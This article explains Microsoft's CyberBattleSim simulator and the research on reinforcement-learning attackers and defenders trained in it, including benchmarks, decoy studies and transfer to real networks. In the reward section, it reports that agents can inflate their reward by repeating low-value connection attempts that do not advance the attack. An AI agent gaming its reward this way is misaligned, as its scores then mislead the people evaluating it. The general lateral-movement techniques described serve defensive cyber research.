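# CyberBattleSim: Microsoft's simulated enterprise network for autonomous cyber agents

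## How CyberBattleSim models a network under attack

CyberBattleSim is an open-source Python program that simulates a company's computer network with an intruder already inside it. Microsoft released it in April 2021 for research on autonomous agents, meaning programs that choose and carry out a series of operations without a person directing each one. An attacking agent starts with control of one machine and tries to take over others. A simple defender can work against the attacker by wiping machines it finds infected.

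CyberBattleSim simulates one stage of an attack, lateral movement, in which an intruder who already controls one machine spreads to others in the same network. The first machine compromised is rarely the one the intruder wants. An employee's laptop, for example, is easier to get into than a customer database, but it may hold a password that brings the intruder closer to the database. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025) lists the main techniques for lateral movement: stealing credentials (passwords, keys, login tokens) and using them elsewhere, exploiting flaws in services that other machines offer over the network, and escalating privileges from an ordinary user's to an administrator's. CyberBattleSim includes a version of each technique but does not simulate the original break-in, which it assumes has already happened.

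Microsoft designed CyberBattleSim for agents that learn by reinforcement learning. The agent tries an action, observes what changed, and receives a numerical reward or penalty. Over many repetitions, it comes to favour the actions that lead to the most reward in the long run. Each action is called a step, and one run of the simulation from start to end is called an episode. In its announcement, Microsoft compared the simulation to video games, where learning agents had already beaten human players, with the network in place of the game and computer commands in place of moves.

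CyberBattleSim connects the simulated network to the learning algorithm through OpenAI Gym, a toolkit that defines a common format for their exchange. The algorithm sends an action, and the environment returns an observation, a reward and a signal indicating whether the episode is over. An algorithm written for a video game can therefore, in principle, control the simulated attacker.

### Origin and upkeep

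The Microsoft 365 Defender Research Team built CyberBattleSim. Work began in February 2020, according to Microsoft's project page, *CyberBattleSim*, and the team released it publicly on April 8, 2021. William Blum, a research engineer, signed the announcement. The project's README, reproduced on the *CyberBattleSim* page of the software index Ecosyste.ms, credits Blum and twelve others. The project's MIT licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code.

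Microsoft said it wanted to automate more of defenders' work and to learn how a network's layout and configuration affect an intruder's ability to spread. The team thought it unnecessary to model actual network traffic for that purpose. In the README, the team calls the simulation "admittedly simplistic" and invites others to refine it.

The project is still active, though Microsoft does not seem to be developing it quickly. Ecosyste.ms recorded a code update in March 2025, and a directory page, MeshKore's *CyberBattleSim* (2026), lists activity as late as March 30, 2026. Some development has moved outside the company. For instance, *Continuous CyberBattleSim* (2026) presents C-CyberBattleSim, an extended version that generates its networks from data on vulnerabilities in real systems.

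### Nodes, vulnerabilities and firewall rules

CyberBattleSim represents a network as a graph of nodes with connections between them. A node usually stands for a machine, but can also stand for a user account, a storage service or a code repository. An attacker that gains control of a node "owns" it. Whoever sets up the simulation gives each node a numerical value, a list of named properties (such as running Windows 10 or a particular web server), the services it offers, the credentials those services accept, and a set of vulnerabilities.

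The vulnerabilities carry most of the model. Each has a precondition, which is a Boolean formula over the node's properties. A formula such as "Windows and not Win10Patched", to make up an example, would switch a flaw on for unpatched Windows machines and off for everything else. Each vulnerability also has a probability that an attempt succeeds, and an outcome. Microsoft predefined these outcomes:

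- a leaked credential, which opens a particular node through a particular port;
- a leaked reference to another node, whose existence the attacker then knows of;
- leaked properties of a node;
- privilege escalation on the node;
- ownership of the node.

To simulate an exploit, the program checks whether the formula holds, compares a random number with the success probability, and updates its record of what the attacker knows and owns. It never runs exploit code. Microsoft considers this a safeguard because an agent trained on such abstractions cannot be used directly against a real system.

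Each node has firewall rules that set which protocols may come in and which may go out. An attacker can't use a correct password to log in to a service that the rules block.

### What the attacker can do and see

The attacker has three kinds of action, all of which it launches from nodes it already owns. A local attack exploits a vulnerability on the owned node itself, for example by reading login tokens from the system's cache. A remote attack exploits a vulnerability on another node the attacker has discovered, such as a SharePoint site that exposes passwords. The third action, connect, uses a credential to sign in to another node and, if it succeeds, gives the attacker ownership of that node. According to *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley, 2021), connect works only if the attacker has discovered the target, the port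 matches a service running there, and the credential belongs to that target.

The attacker sees only part of the graph, a condition known as partial observability. It starts with its own node and learns of others only through its actions. After every step it receives an observation. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) divides the observation's fields into two groups. One group covers the last step: how many nodes it uncovered, whether a lateral move succeeded and which credentials it found. The other accumulates over the episode and includes the number of discovered nodes, their known properties and all known credentials.

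The reward depends mainly on the value of the nodes the attacker takes, so a SQL database server brings a larger reward than a test machine. Kunz and colleagues noted that the kind of action and its result also affect the reward. An agent can gain reward without advancing the attack, so Microsoft compares agents by the number of steps they need to reach their goal as well as by the reward they accumulate. In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) warned of agents that raise their reward this way by repeating low-value connection attempts.

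### One attack, action by action

Microsoft's announcement illustrates all this with an intruder who starts on a Windows 7 machine and ends up in a SQL database. Microsoft tells it as four moves. In terms of the simulator's action types it most naturally comes to six, because stealing a credential and using it are separate actions:

1. From the Windows 7 machine, the attacker launches a remote attack on a Windows 8 machine, through a flaw in the file-sharing protocol SMB. The outcome is ownership.
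2. On the Windows 8 machine, a local attack turns up a cached credential for another Windows 7 machine.
3. The attacker connects to that machine with the credential and owns it.
4. A remote attack on a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software, gives it the company's web server.
5. A local attack there leaks connection strings, the lines of configuration with which a web application logs in to its database.
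6. The attacker connects to the SQL database, the most valuable node on the route.

Two of the six actions steal a credential without capturing anything. The credential's value becomes clear only when the attacker uses it, so a learning agent has to work out that the later success depended on the earlier theft.

### ToyCTF and the chain network

Most experiments use one of two networks that come with the program. One of them, ToyCTF, is named after capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into prepared systems to reach hidden targets. Its ten nodes are the Client machine, where the attacker starts, and nine others that imitate a small company's website, code repository and cloud services. Firewall rules limit which nodes can reach which.

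The Website node, for example, accepts connections from any node. Kunz and colleagues describe three vulnerabilities in it. One exposes other hosts, another reveals a browsable directory containing a text file, and the third yields more credentials when the attacker reads that file.

Walter and colleagues used the solved example in Microsoft's repository to infer an efficient route through the whole network. It runs from the Client to the Website, then to a GitHub project, a cloud storage account, the website's directory, a SharePoint site and the Azure resource manager, the console that controls the company's cloud machines. The attacker then returns to both the Website and the resource manager as a user named "monitor", and finally takes over a virtual machine in the cloud. ToyCTF represents privilege escalation by making the two "monitor" accounts separate nodes. An attacker who knows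 the route needs only about 20 actions, by Microsoft's count.

The chain network is more regular, a line of alternating Linux and Windows machines with a start node at one end and a machine that holds the flag at the other. The experimenter sets the length. In Microsoft's source code, every machine along the line has a value of 100 and the flag machine has a value of 1,000. Each owned machine has one vulnerability that leaks the password to the next machine, so the attacker repeatedly finds a password and then uses it to connect.

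The agent has to learn the chain because the productive action differs between the two operating systems. A command that is useful and carries a small penalty on one can be a trap with a large penalty on the other. The penalties below are subtracted from the reward.

| Local attack | On a Linux node | On a Windows node |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the command history | Reveals the next node, cost 1 | Trap, cost 100 |
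| Scan recently opened files | Trap, cost 10 | Reveals the next node, cost 1 |
| Try to become administrator with "sudo" | Trap, cost 100 | Trap, cost 100 |
| Crack the KeepPassX password store | Leaks the next password, cost 1 | Trap, cost 100 |
| Crack the KeepPass password store | Not available | Leaks the next password, cost 1 |

Microsoft's *Benchmark on baseline agent implementations* trains an agent on a chain of one length and tests it on a chain of another, to check whether it has learned which attack suits which operating system. An agent that has only memorised the right sequence of moves will do badly on a chain longer than the one it trained on.

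### Why choosing an action is hard

Microsoft identified the large number of possible actions as a particular obstacle for reinforcement learning. A video game typically offers a handful of moves at a time, whereas every action in CyberBattleSim takes parameters. The connect action takes the most: a source node, a target node, a port and a credential.

In the chain network's code, a chain with ten machines in its middle section has twelve nodes, eight named ports and eleven passwords. That makes 11,616 possible connect actions (12 sources × 11 targets × 8 ports × 11 passwords), compared with 60 local attacks and 264 remote ones. Doubling the number of nodes to 24 raises the connect actions to 101,568, almost nine times as many, because the numbers of sources, targets and credentials all grow and are multiplied together. Very few of all these actions are useful at any given moment. At the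 first step, exactly one accomplishes anything, because the start node has a single vulnerability and the attacker knows of no other node.

Many of the remaining actions are invalid, for instance because they refer to a node the attacker has not found. Kunz and colleagues reported that an invalid action crashed the environment. The algorithms in standard learning libraries don't check whether an action is valid before picking it, so the team had to write a layer of code that catches invalid actions and can penalise the agent for them.

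Credentials add another difficulty because a password found at one step may open a node that the attacker can use only much later. Many reinforcement learning agents have no internal memory and choose each action from the current observation alone, so they lose any information that the observation leaves out or that their designers drop to keep it small. One of the baseline agents included with CyberBattleSim avoids this problem with a fixed rule. According to Walter and colleagues, it tries any unused credential it holds before doing anything else.

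### The scripted defender

Researchers can run the simulation with or without a defender. The built-in defender does not learn. At regular intervals it checks randomly chosen nodes, and if the attacker is present, detects it with a fixed probability. It then reimages the node, wiping and reinstalling it so that the attacker loses control. Reimaging takes several steps. The node is offline during this time, according to *Static Defenders*, which documents a defender adapted from Microsoft's for the C-CyberBattleSim version.

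Reimaging a node takes it offline, so the defender has an availability limit, a minimum share of the network that must keep running. Without it, the defender could shut the attacker out by reimaging every node at once. In the README's example, the limit is 80%, and the attacker wins by either owning every node or pushing availability below the limit. If all nodes count equally, a defender on a twelve-node network loses as soon as three are offline at the same time.

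The same example sets the defender to scan two nodes every five steps, with a detection probability of 0.6. The size setting of 10 covers only the middle of the chain, and the code adds the start node and the flag machine, for twelve nodes in total. Each infected node therefore has a 10% chance of being caught per scan (2/12 × 0.6) and lasts ten scans on average, or about 50 steps. If the defender can draw the same node twice in one scan, the figures are 9.75% and 51 steps. The README describes the network as having ten nodes, which would give a 12% chance per scan and an average survival of about 40 steps.

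Fifty steps is more than twice the 22 actions that a flawless run along this chain takes, eleven to find passwords and eleven to make connections. But the risk adds up across nodes. At the scans after steps 5, 10, 15 and 20, a flawless attacker would hold two, five, seven and ten captured nodes. With a 10% chance of losing each node at each scan, it should expect to lose about two along the way and have to retake them. It can never lose every node, because the code exempts the start node from reimaging.

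The built-in defender ignores what the attacker has done and where it is heading. Kunz and colleagues pointed out that Microsoft's code already contained other defensive operations, such as blocking a type of traffic or stopping a service, which this defender never used. Even so, the defender complicates learning. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. According to C-CyberBattleSim's documentation, an active defender breaks this assumption because the next state also depends on the defender's internal logic.

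## Experiments with attackers and defenders trained in the simulator

The first results, which Microsoft published in its 2021 announcement, came from training one attacker in a small network without training a defender. Many later studies kept this simple setup.

### Microsoft's benchmark

Microsoft gave three reference figures for a game modelled on a capture-the-flag contest. An attacker choosing actions at random took about 500 steps in the one run shown, a person takes about 50 on average at the first attempt, and the best strategy takes about 20. The network never changes, so people who replay the game soon memorise the route, and the figure of 50 applies only to newcomers. Many of the random attacker's attempts failed because a firewall rule blocked them or the password was wrong. Microsoft said such erratic behaviour should quickly trigger alarms in a real network.

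The learning attackers used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate, Q(s,a), of the future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After every step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. After repeated corrections, the estimated value of stealing a password can include the reward for later capturing the machine it unlocks. Tabular Q-learning stores the estimates in a table, while deep Q-learning approximates them with a neural network. Both choose some actions at random to keep discovering new ones.

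Microsoft plotted how many actions each algorithm needed to take over a whole network. Q-learning reached what Microsoft called human level within 50 episodes, while some other algorithms still performed poorly. But the human figure comes from the capture-the-flag game, and the algorithms played on a different network, which the benchmark page in Microsoft's repository identifies as the chain with a size setting of 10. A flawless run there takes 22 actions, so the two games are about equally long, but the chain repeats the same pattern throughout and Microsoft reported no human score for it. The result therefore shows that the attacker learned to take over the network in few actions, but not that it matched people at the same task.

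Microsoft also trained an attacker on a chain network of size 4 and tested it on one of size 10, then did the reverse. The attacker performed well both times, but the results depended on what it could observe. On a single network, tabular Q-learning did best with features tied to the network's size, such as the number of nodes discovered so far. For transfer between sizes, a sliding window of recently discovered ports and node properties worked better. A longer chain contains no new kinds of machines or vulnerabilities, so the test doesn't show how the attacker would perform in a network with a different layout.

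### Decoys and honeypots in ToyCTF

Walter and colleagues used the ToyCTF network to study deception without an active defender. They added three kinds of bait. A decoy looks like a real node, but the attacker can never take it over. The attacker can take over a honeypot, but it is worth nothing and is full of false credentials and links to dummy machines. The false credentials, called honeytokens, don't give access to anything.

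The attacker lost 100 points on first connecting to a decoy or honeypot, 10 for using a false credential and 1 for repeating a mistake. Following a false link cost nothing except time. Against this, capturing a real node earned 1,000 points and winning earned 5,000. The team tested four of the attackers that come with CyberBattleSim and counted how often each one took over the whole real network:

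| Attacker | Wins with decoys | Wins with honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | 65.04% | 27.36% |
| Random choice among valid actions | 59.08% | 18.92% |
| Deep Q-learning | 58.64% | 18.68% |
| Credential lookup (tries unused credentials first) | 0% | 0% |

Deep Q-learning did no better than the random attacker. How much this shows about the trained attacker depends on what the averages cover, which Walter and colleagues don't state. The percentages appear in the caption to charts of wins against the number of decoys or honeypots, and the arithmetic suggests that each percentage is an average over all the settings in a chart. The team ran 250 episodes per experiment and raised the number of decoys from zero to nine, which makes ten settings and 2,500 episodes. All six non-zero percentages correspond to a whole number of wins out of 2,500 (1,466 for deep Q-learning with decoys,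 1,477 for the random attacker). Six arbitrary percentages with two decimals would all do so only about once in 4,000 times.

If that reading is right, each average includes the setting without any bait and the earliest training episodes, when the learners still picked about 90% of their actions at random. The tie with the random attacker would then not measure how good the deep Q-learning attacker was once trained. The credential-lookup attacker would also have never won even in an unbaited network, so its zero is not evidence that decoys work.

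The random attacker also benefited from choosing only among valid actions, which are few at any moment in so small a network, and from episodes that could last 5,000 steps, 250 times the length of the best route. Walter and colleagues noted that deep Q-learning may fail to settle on a good strategy in small problems where the tabular version succeeds. Their tabular attacker used a discount factor of 0.015, so a reward of 1,000 points counted as 15 when it was one step away and about 0.2 when it was two steps away. This attacker won most often despite barely planning ahead, presumably because a successful exploit earned 50 points immediately.

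Honeypots reduced the random attacker's wins about as much as the learning attackers' wins. A random attacker has no expectations to exploit, so the honeypots must have hindered it by adding worthless actions to its choices. Walter and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why honeypots outperform decoys.

Decoys near the start of the attack route reduced the attacker's wins and wasted its actions more than decoys near the end, because the attacker has already collected most of the rewards by the time it reaches the later ones. When only one decoy was used, copies of the cloud storage account (step 3 of the route) and the resource manager (step 6) affected the tabular and credential-lookup attackers. A copy of the website (step 1) also affected deep Q-learning. The team reasonably described its findings as expected and as a sanity check on the new code.

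### A defender that learns

Kunz and colleagues added a learning defender to the simulator in an extension called MARLon. At each step, the defender can reimage a node, block or allow a type of traffic, or stop or start a service. It sees which nodes the attacker has infected, which a real defender can't count on knowing. Its reward is the negative of the attacker's latest reward, and it loses 5,000 points if availability drops below 60%.

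The team trained agents in ToyCTF for 300,000 steps, in episodes of up to 2,000 steps, and usually averaged scores over 25 test episodes. It used two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, which directly adjust the probability of choosing each action. PPO also limits how much one update can change those probabilities.

Before any contest could take place, the attacker had to cope with the mass of invalid actions. MARLon replaces each one with a random valid action, and the team compared three ways of rewarding an A2C attacker when this happened:

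- With a penalty of 1 point, the attacker scored 0. It stopped using the connect action, most versions of which are invalid, and so never moved through the network.
- When it kept whatever the substitute action earned, it scored 283, though it received credit for actions it had not chosen.
- When it got a reward of exactly 0, it scored 359. Trying something new now cost nothing, and the attacker could tell which of its own choices paid.

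The failure under the penalty is clear. The difference between 283 and 359 is less certain, because an A2C attacker trained the same way as the one that scored 359 scores only 320.6 in a later test on the same undefended network.

A second problem appeared when attacker and defender trained together. Whenever the defender broke its availability limit, the episode ended and the attacker had to start again. An inexperienced defender broke the limit constantly, so the attacker rarely saw more than the first part of the network. By the time the defender had learned to respect the limit, the attacker was too far behind to recover. It scored 6, whether or not a defender was present, while an attacker acting at random scored 61.2 in episodes of only 140 steps. When the team kept the 5,000-point penalty but let the episode continue, the attacker's score against the defender it trained with rose to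 96.4.

That defender's opponent had never learned to attack, so the first result alone would have made the defender look almost perfect. A low attacker score is evidence of good defence only if the same attacker does well when there is no defender.

The main comparison passes that check. It uses an A2C attacker trained alone on an undefended network:

| Opponent of the A2C attacker | Attacker's average reward | 95% interval |
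|---|---|---|
| None | 320.6 | 286.5 to 354.7 |
| PPO defender trained against a random attacker | 127.1 | 75.0 to 179.2 |
| PPO defender trained jointly with a PPO attacker | 98.5 | 75.9 to 121.1 |

Either defender cuts the attacker's reward by well over half. Kunz and colleagues also concluded that joint training produces a better defender, but the jointly trained defender's interval lies entirely inside the other's, so the data are compatible with no difference. The attacker trained without a defender, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker that has learned to expect one.

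It is harder to tell whether joint training helps the attacker, because the paper reports two different scores for what looks like the same test. The jointly trained PPO attacker, facing no defender, scores 309.7 in one table and 117.9 in another. Both tables give 96.4 for the same attacker against its jointly trained opponent. If 309.7 is correct, the attacker learned about as well as one trained alone (320.2), and the defender cuts its reward by about two thirds. If 117.9 is correct, joint training produced a weak attacker and the defender makes only a small difference. Kunz and colleagues call the benefit to attackers "much less obvious".

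Shashkov, Hemberg and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial agent-learning for cybersecurity*, ran a similar contest on a six-node chain and gave the defender much less information. The defender observes the time, how often it has reimaged each node and which nodes are running, but not where the attacker is. It can only reimage a node or do nothing. The team also changed the scoring so that the attacker loses what it has earned from a node when the defender reimages it.

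Besides A2C, the team tried evolutionary strategies, which make random changes to a neural network and move towards the versions that score better, and mixtures of the two approaches. After 24 hours of training per method, every attacker played 100 episodes against every defender. The best attacker was trained with A2C and averaged 349 points, compared with 38 for an untrained one. The best defender, trained with a mixed method, held attackers to an average of 189, compared with 325 when there was no defender. An untrained defender that reimaged machines at random held them to 279. Two trained defenders, one of them trained with A2C, did worse than the untrained one, with attackers averaging 296 and 300 against them.

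Shashkov and colleagues suggested that A2C struggles to train a defender because the attacker keeps changing as it learns. They trained only one network per method and declined to draw conclusions about statistical significance. Their attacker design makes it easier to choose among 1,542 possible actions by splitting the choice into steps. It picks the type of action, then the target, then the source and credential if needed, using a separate network for each decision. This design averaged 295 points, while a single network with three times as many weights, trained with the same method, averaged 217.

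Agents in both studies specialised narrowly. Kunz and colleagues found that a defender trained against a PPO attacker could do well against that attacker but poorly against an A2C one. Shashkov and colleagues said their agents would be ineffective in a network with a different layout. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) reports similar evidence from another simulator. Its trained attackers and defenders outperformed hand-written policies for the same roles, but the defenders' costs rose significantly when they faced the trained attackers.

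One remedy is to train a pool of strategies for each side and play every attacker against every defender. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) takes this approach. Its survey of simulators excludes the standard CyberBattleSim, where only the attacker learns, but lists the multi-agent extension as a candidate.

### Looking inside a learning attacker

A reward score measures how well an attacker performs but not what it has learned, so Goel and colleagues tracked the attacker's internal estimates during training. They used a 12-node capture-the-flag network and chains of 22, 100 and 500 nodes. They mainly studied a deep Q-learning attacker with a discount factor of 0.95, which outperformed the random, tabular and credential-lookup attackers by a margin that grew with the size of the network.

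Attackers that began with mostly random actions and gradually relied more on their estimates found more nodes and earned more reward than attackers that did the opposite. As training went on, the action with the highest average estimated value in the 22- and 100-node chains became cracking the KeePass password store, which is sensible because on Windows nodes it reveals the next password. In the 500-node chain, it was a remote probe that checks whether a machine runs Windows. Goel and colleagues interpreted this as a strategy of reconnaissance before exploitation. But the probe captures no nodes and yields no passwords, so an attacker that had failed to learn the chain could show the same preference.

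Their clearest negative finding was that prioritised experience replay, a common technique for speeding up learning, made learning less stable and final rewards lower in the 100- and 500-node chains. A deep Q-learning agent stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. Prioritised replay favours the steps with the largest prediction error, the bracketed term in the Q-learning formula. The attacker kept returning to surprising but unimportant events, and the errors took longer to shrink.

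A PPO attacker in the 500-node chain failed in another way. For the first 18 episodes it spread its choices over many actions. That variety collapsed between episodes 19 and 25, while rewards were still improving, and performance fell only afterwards. From episode 28 until training ended at episode 50, its preferred action was always the same attempt to connect to a Git service. A developer monitoring the variety of actions would have seen the problem before rewards fell. The detailed evidence for this warning sign comes from one algorithm in one network.

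Goel and colleagues then changed the capture-the-flag network during training. In one version, a defender reset each compromised node with a probability of 0.3, and the attacker's reward fell to about 60–70% of its undisturbed level. In another, a defender twice disabled the action the attacker preferred at the time. The prediction error rose about sevenfold the first time, but reward dipped only briefly as the attacker switched to other actions.

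These results are not enough to conclude that patching is nearly useless. The first action removed was a probe for Linux machines, which only identifies an operating system, so removing it should hinder the attacker little. It is also somewhat unclear what the attacker was doing. The paper's description of this network includes actions such as searching a browser's history and reading a web page's content, but its list of action labels for the same network contains none of these and consists largely of actions from the chain.

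### Recognising the stage of an attack

Defenders could also use the simulator as a source of labelled data. In *Preliminary Investigation into Uncertainty-Aware Attack Stage Classification*, Gaudenzi, Nodari and colleagues (2025) trained a program to infer how far an intrusion has progressed. They built a network on CyberBattleSim in which every device can reach every other. The attacker has to find a credential and then the target device it opens, and the locations of both are random in each run. Acquiring the credential and reaching the target divide the attack into three stages.

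The team wanted the classifier to recognise when it was likely to be wrong. An ordinary classifier outputs a probability for each stage, and these can look confident even for an input unlike anything in its training. This one outputs an amount of evidence, eₖ, for each of the K stages. Its uncertainty is

u = K / S, where S is the sum of (eₖ + 1) over all stages.

With three stages and no evidence, S is 3 and the uncertainty is at its maximum of 1. With 27 units of evidence in total, S is 30 and the uncertainty falls to 0.1.

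The team first tested ten conventional classifiers. The best two, gradient boosting and a support vector classifier, identified the stage correctly 82.64% of the time. Because some stages are more common than others, a better baseline than chance is a model that always gives the most common stage. One of the ten classifiers, a recurrent neural network, had precision and recall scores matching such a model's and an accuracy of 57.95%, so about 58% was achievable without learning anything. Simple logistic regression reached 82.40%, so the more elaborate conventional methods improved accuracy by at most 0.24 percentage points.

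On clean data, the new classifier's uncertainty was low when it was right and higher when it was wrong, as Gaudenzi and colleagues had hoped. They then flipped 20% or 40% of the input bits. Noise in the observations of the network raised the uncertainty, as it should, but noise in the two inputs that report the separating events did not do so reliably. A corrupted report can look normal, and the classifier then gave wrong answers with low uncertainty. At high noise, its accuracy fell below the one in three expected from guessing because it favoured the rarest stage.

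The clean results come from an easier problem than a defender would face. The classifier receives direct reports of the events that define the stages, whereas a security team would have to infer that someone had stolen a credential. The data also contain no ordinary users, which the researchers justified by comparison with honeypots, where nearly all activity is hostile. The classifier trained on examples with 40% of their bits flipped, so the noisy tests resembled its training data and don't show whether it would recognise a new method of attack. The researchers called the work preliminary and left repeated training runs and more varied scenarios for later.

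## How far results carry over to real networks

No published study appears to have run an agent trained in CyberBattleSim against running machines. Microsoft tested transfer between chains of different lengths, but only within the simulator. The evidence on real networks is therefore indirect, and comes from what the simulation leaves out and from similar tools whose agents were tested on running machines.

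### What the simulation leaves out

CyberBattleSim has no network traffic, running software or employee activity. Every attacker action takes one step, whether it represents reading a file or breaking into a server. The built-in defender does not adapt to the attacker. The attacker chooses from vulnerabilities that the network's designer specified, so results can't show whether an agent would find a previously unknown flaw.

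The lack of simulated employees may matter most for a trained defender. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of employees in a cyber range, an isolated network of running machines built for practising attack and defence. An automated attacker had two hours to spread through 37 virtual machines, and the defender could power off a machine or cut it off from other parts of the network. The defender was penalised for machines the attacker controlled and for machines it took out of service itself. The learning defenders had trained in the MAL Simulator. In the table, lower penalties are better. The "guided" attacker headed for one target, while the "exploratory" one roamed.

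| Defender | Guided attacker, no users | Guided attacker, simulated users | Exploratory attacker, simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule: acts on every alert | 4,721 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained without alert errors | 6,307 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Trained with 1% false and 1% missed alerts | 3,214 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | Not tested | 2,956 | 2,875 |

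The simulated users sent emails, opened files and logged in to other machines. Their activity roughly doubled the rate of false alerts. Against the guided attacker, the costs of the three active automated defenders rose by 80% to 109%, mainly because the defenders disabled more machines. Against the exploratory attacker, costs rose by only 5% to 14%, possibly because that attacker's scanning already set off alerts among the users' machines. Human defenders were much better than the automated ones at ignoring false alerts, but only five people were tested.

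CyberBattleSim's built-in defender can miss an intruder, but it never mistakes a healthy node for an infected one. The learning defender that Kunz and colleagues added receives a correct list of infected nodes, so it never learns that an alert can be wrong. In the cyber range, the defender that similarly trained without alert errors had the highest cost.

The order in which the attacker and defender move can also change a result. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, trained defenders in MiniCAGE, a simulator with 13 hosts where the best possible score is 0. A defender that always moved first in training scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. A defender that always moved second in training lost far less when the order was switched, going from −15.8 to −21.0. In CyberBattleSim, the attacker moves first and the defender responds within the same step.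 That was the safer order for training in MiniCAGE, but attackers and defenders on a real network don't take turns.

Because the simulator doesn't model monitored traffic, it mostly makes attackers look more effective than they would be on a real network. A wrong password uses up one step and perhaps brings a small penalty in the simulator, whereas a burst of failed logins on a monitored network could end the attack. An attacker that succeeds by trying many things quickly may therefore rank above a more careful one in the simulator but below it in practice.

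### Microsoft's case for abstraction

Microsoft defended the simple design by saying that it is fast, lets researchers focus on lateral movement, and makes trained agents unusable against real systems.

Speed is a strong argument for training in simulation. Nyberg's team trained its defenders on 2 million simulated steps. In the cyber range, a defender checked for new alerts every 30 seconds, so the same training on one copy of the network would have taken about 694 days. By contrast, Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023) ran 204,800 simulated steps in about six minutes on two processor cores in *NASimEmu*.

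Whether the simulator's narrow focus is justified depends on the question. Whether bait works better near the start of an attack route than near the end depends largely on how the network is connected, which the simulation represents. How much a defender would reduce the damage from an intrusion also depends on false alerts, timing and unreliable exploits, so a percentage from the simulator does not predict the reduction in a real network.

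A CyberBattleSim agent can't attack real machines directly, because it outputs choices such as a source node, a target node and a credential number, which no real machine accepts as a command. This safeguard is limited, since someone could write a program that translates these choices into working attacks, as Janisch and colleagues did for another simulator. Researchers would have to do the same engineering work to find out whether the agents' skills are of any use outside the simulator.

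### Agents that faced running machines

The early evidence comes from CybORG, an environment that combined a simulation with an emulation, which ran real software on virtual machines. Its developers trained agents in the simulation, then ran them on an emulated network of three hosts in a line. According to Kunz and colleagues, about a third of the transfers failed. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test because the developers never published the emulator and told Janisch and colleagues by email that they had stopped developing it.

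*CyGIL* (2021) introduced another environment, which avoids the transfer from simulation by training agents directly in an emulated network with professional attack tools. One training run on a fairly small network took several days. In *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) later generated a simulator automatically from the emulated network, so that agents could train quickly in the simulator and then return to the emulation.

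NASimEmu pairs a simulator with an emulator that accepts the same actions. The emulator translates each action into commands for Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit, and turns the resulting logs into an observation. An agent trained only in the simulator entered an emulated network of ten virtual hosts, including the router and the attacker's own machine, and recovered sensitive data within 17 steps. Connections and exploits sometimes failed for no obvious reason. The agent happened to cope with this because a failed action left its observation unchanged, so it usually tried the same action again.

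This was a single demonstration, with no reported success rate, on a network whose general layout the agent had seen in training. NASimEmu also leaves out stolen credentials, so the demonstration doesn't cover password theft and reuse, which CyberBattleSim's networks depend on.

The nearest thing to a transfer study of CyberBattleSim moved an attacker into the simulator rather than out of it. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained an attacker in another simulator, CyberWheel, and ran it in CyberBattleSim's chain network without retraining. It had to take over eight nodes to win. When the team only converted CyberBattleSim's observations to the length the attacker expected, the attacker did nothing and won none of 20 episodes. It won all 20 after the team trained an encoder, a small neural network that makes observations from the two simulators statistically similar.

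It is unclear how much of that success came from the attacker itself, because a hand-written translator turned its general intentions into CyberBattleSim actions. The translator chose which node to attack during discovery and cycled through all the vulnerabilities at a later stage, so the attacker did not have to learn which attack suits which operating system. A random attacker also won nothing, but it seems to have chosen among the simulator's raw actions without the translator's help.

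For emulated machines, Saika and colleagues reported only how similar the attackers' choices were. They measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. Compared with the mix of action types chosen by an attacker evaluated on emulated machines, the divergence was 0.085 to 0.087 for the transferred attackers and 0.111 for the original attacker. An attacker with a similar mix can still fail if it takes actions in the wrong order or targets the wrong machines. The team called direct emulation an open challenge, citing mismatched exploit versions, delayed feedback and unpredictable services.

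### Continuous CyberBattleSim

C-CyberBattleSim, the extended version by Franco Terranova, Abdelkader Lahmadi and Isabelle Chrisment, tackles two weaknesses of the original: vulnerabilities made up by hand, and agents that fit only one network. C-CyberBattleSim's *Welcome to the Documentation!* and C-CyberBattleSim's *POMDP Formulation* describe a process in four stages:

1. The program collects data from Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, and from the US National Vulnerability Database. This shows which services are common and which known flaws affect them.
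2. It uses the data to generate many artificial networks that differ in size, services and vulnerabilities. Researchers can reserve some for testing. During training, the program switches networks after a set number of episodes and starts each episode from a randomly selected node.
3. A classifier reads the description of each flaw and predicts what an attacker could achieve with it. The categories are tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, and include privilege escalation, persistence and the theft of data. A flaw can have several.
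4. A language model converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, and a graph neural network, which processes nodes together with their connections, does the same for the part of the network the attacker has discovered.

An action now consists of a source node, a target node, a vulnerability and one of its possible outcomes. Before applying the outcome, the program checks, among other things, that the attacker owns the source and has the necessary privileges, and that the firewall allows the connection. It estimates the chance of success from the flaw's "attack complexity", a rating in the standard scoring system for vulnerabilities.

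The fourth stage lets the agent work on more than one network. In the original, a larger network has many more possible actions, so an agent with one output per action no longer has enough outputs. According to C-CyberBattleSim's *DRL Agent Spaces*, observations and actions are now points in continuous spaces whose number of dimensions stays fixed whatever the network's size. A new vulnerability can also be placed near similar ones the agent has already encountered.

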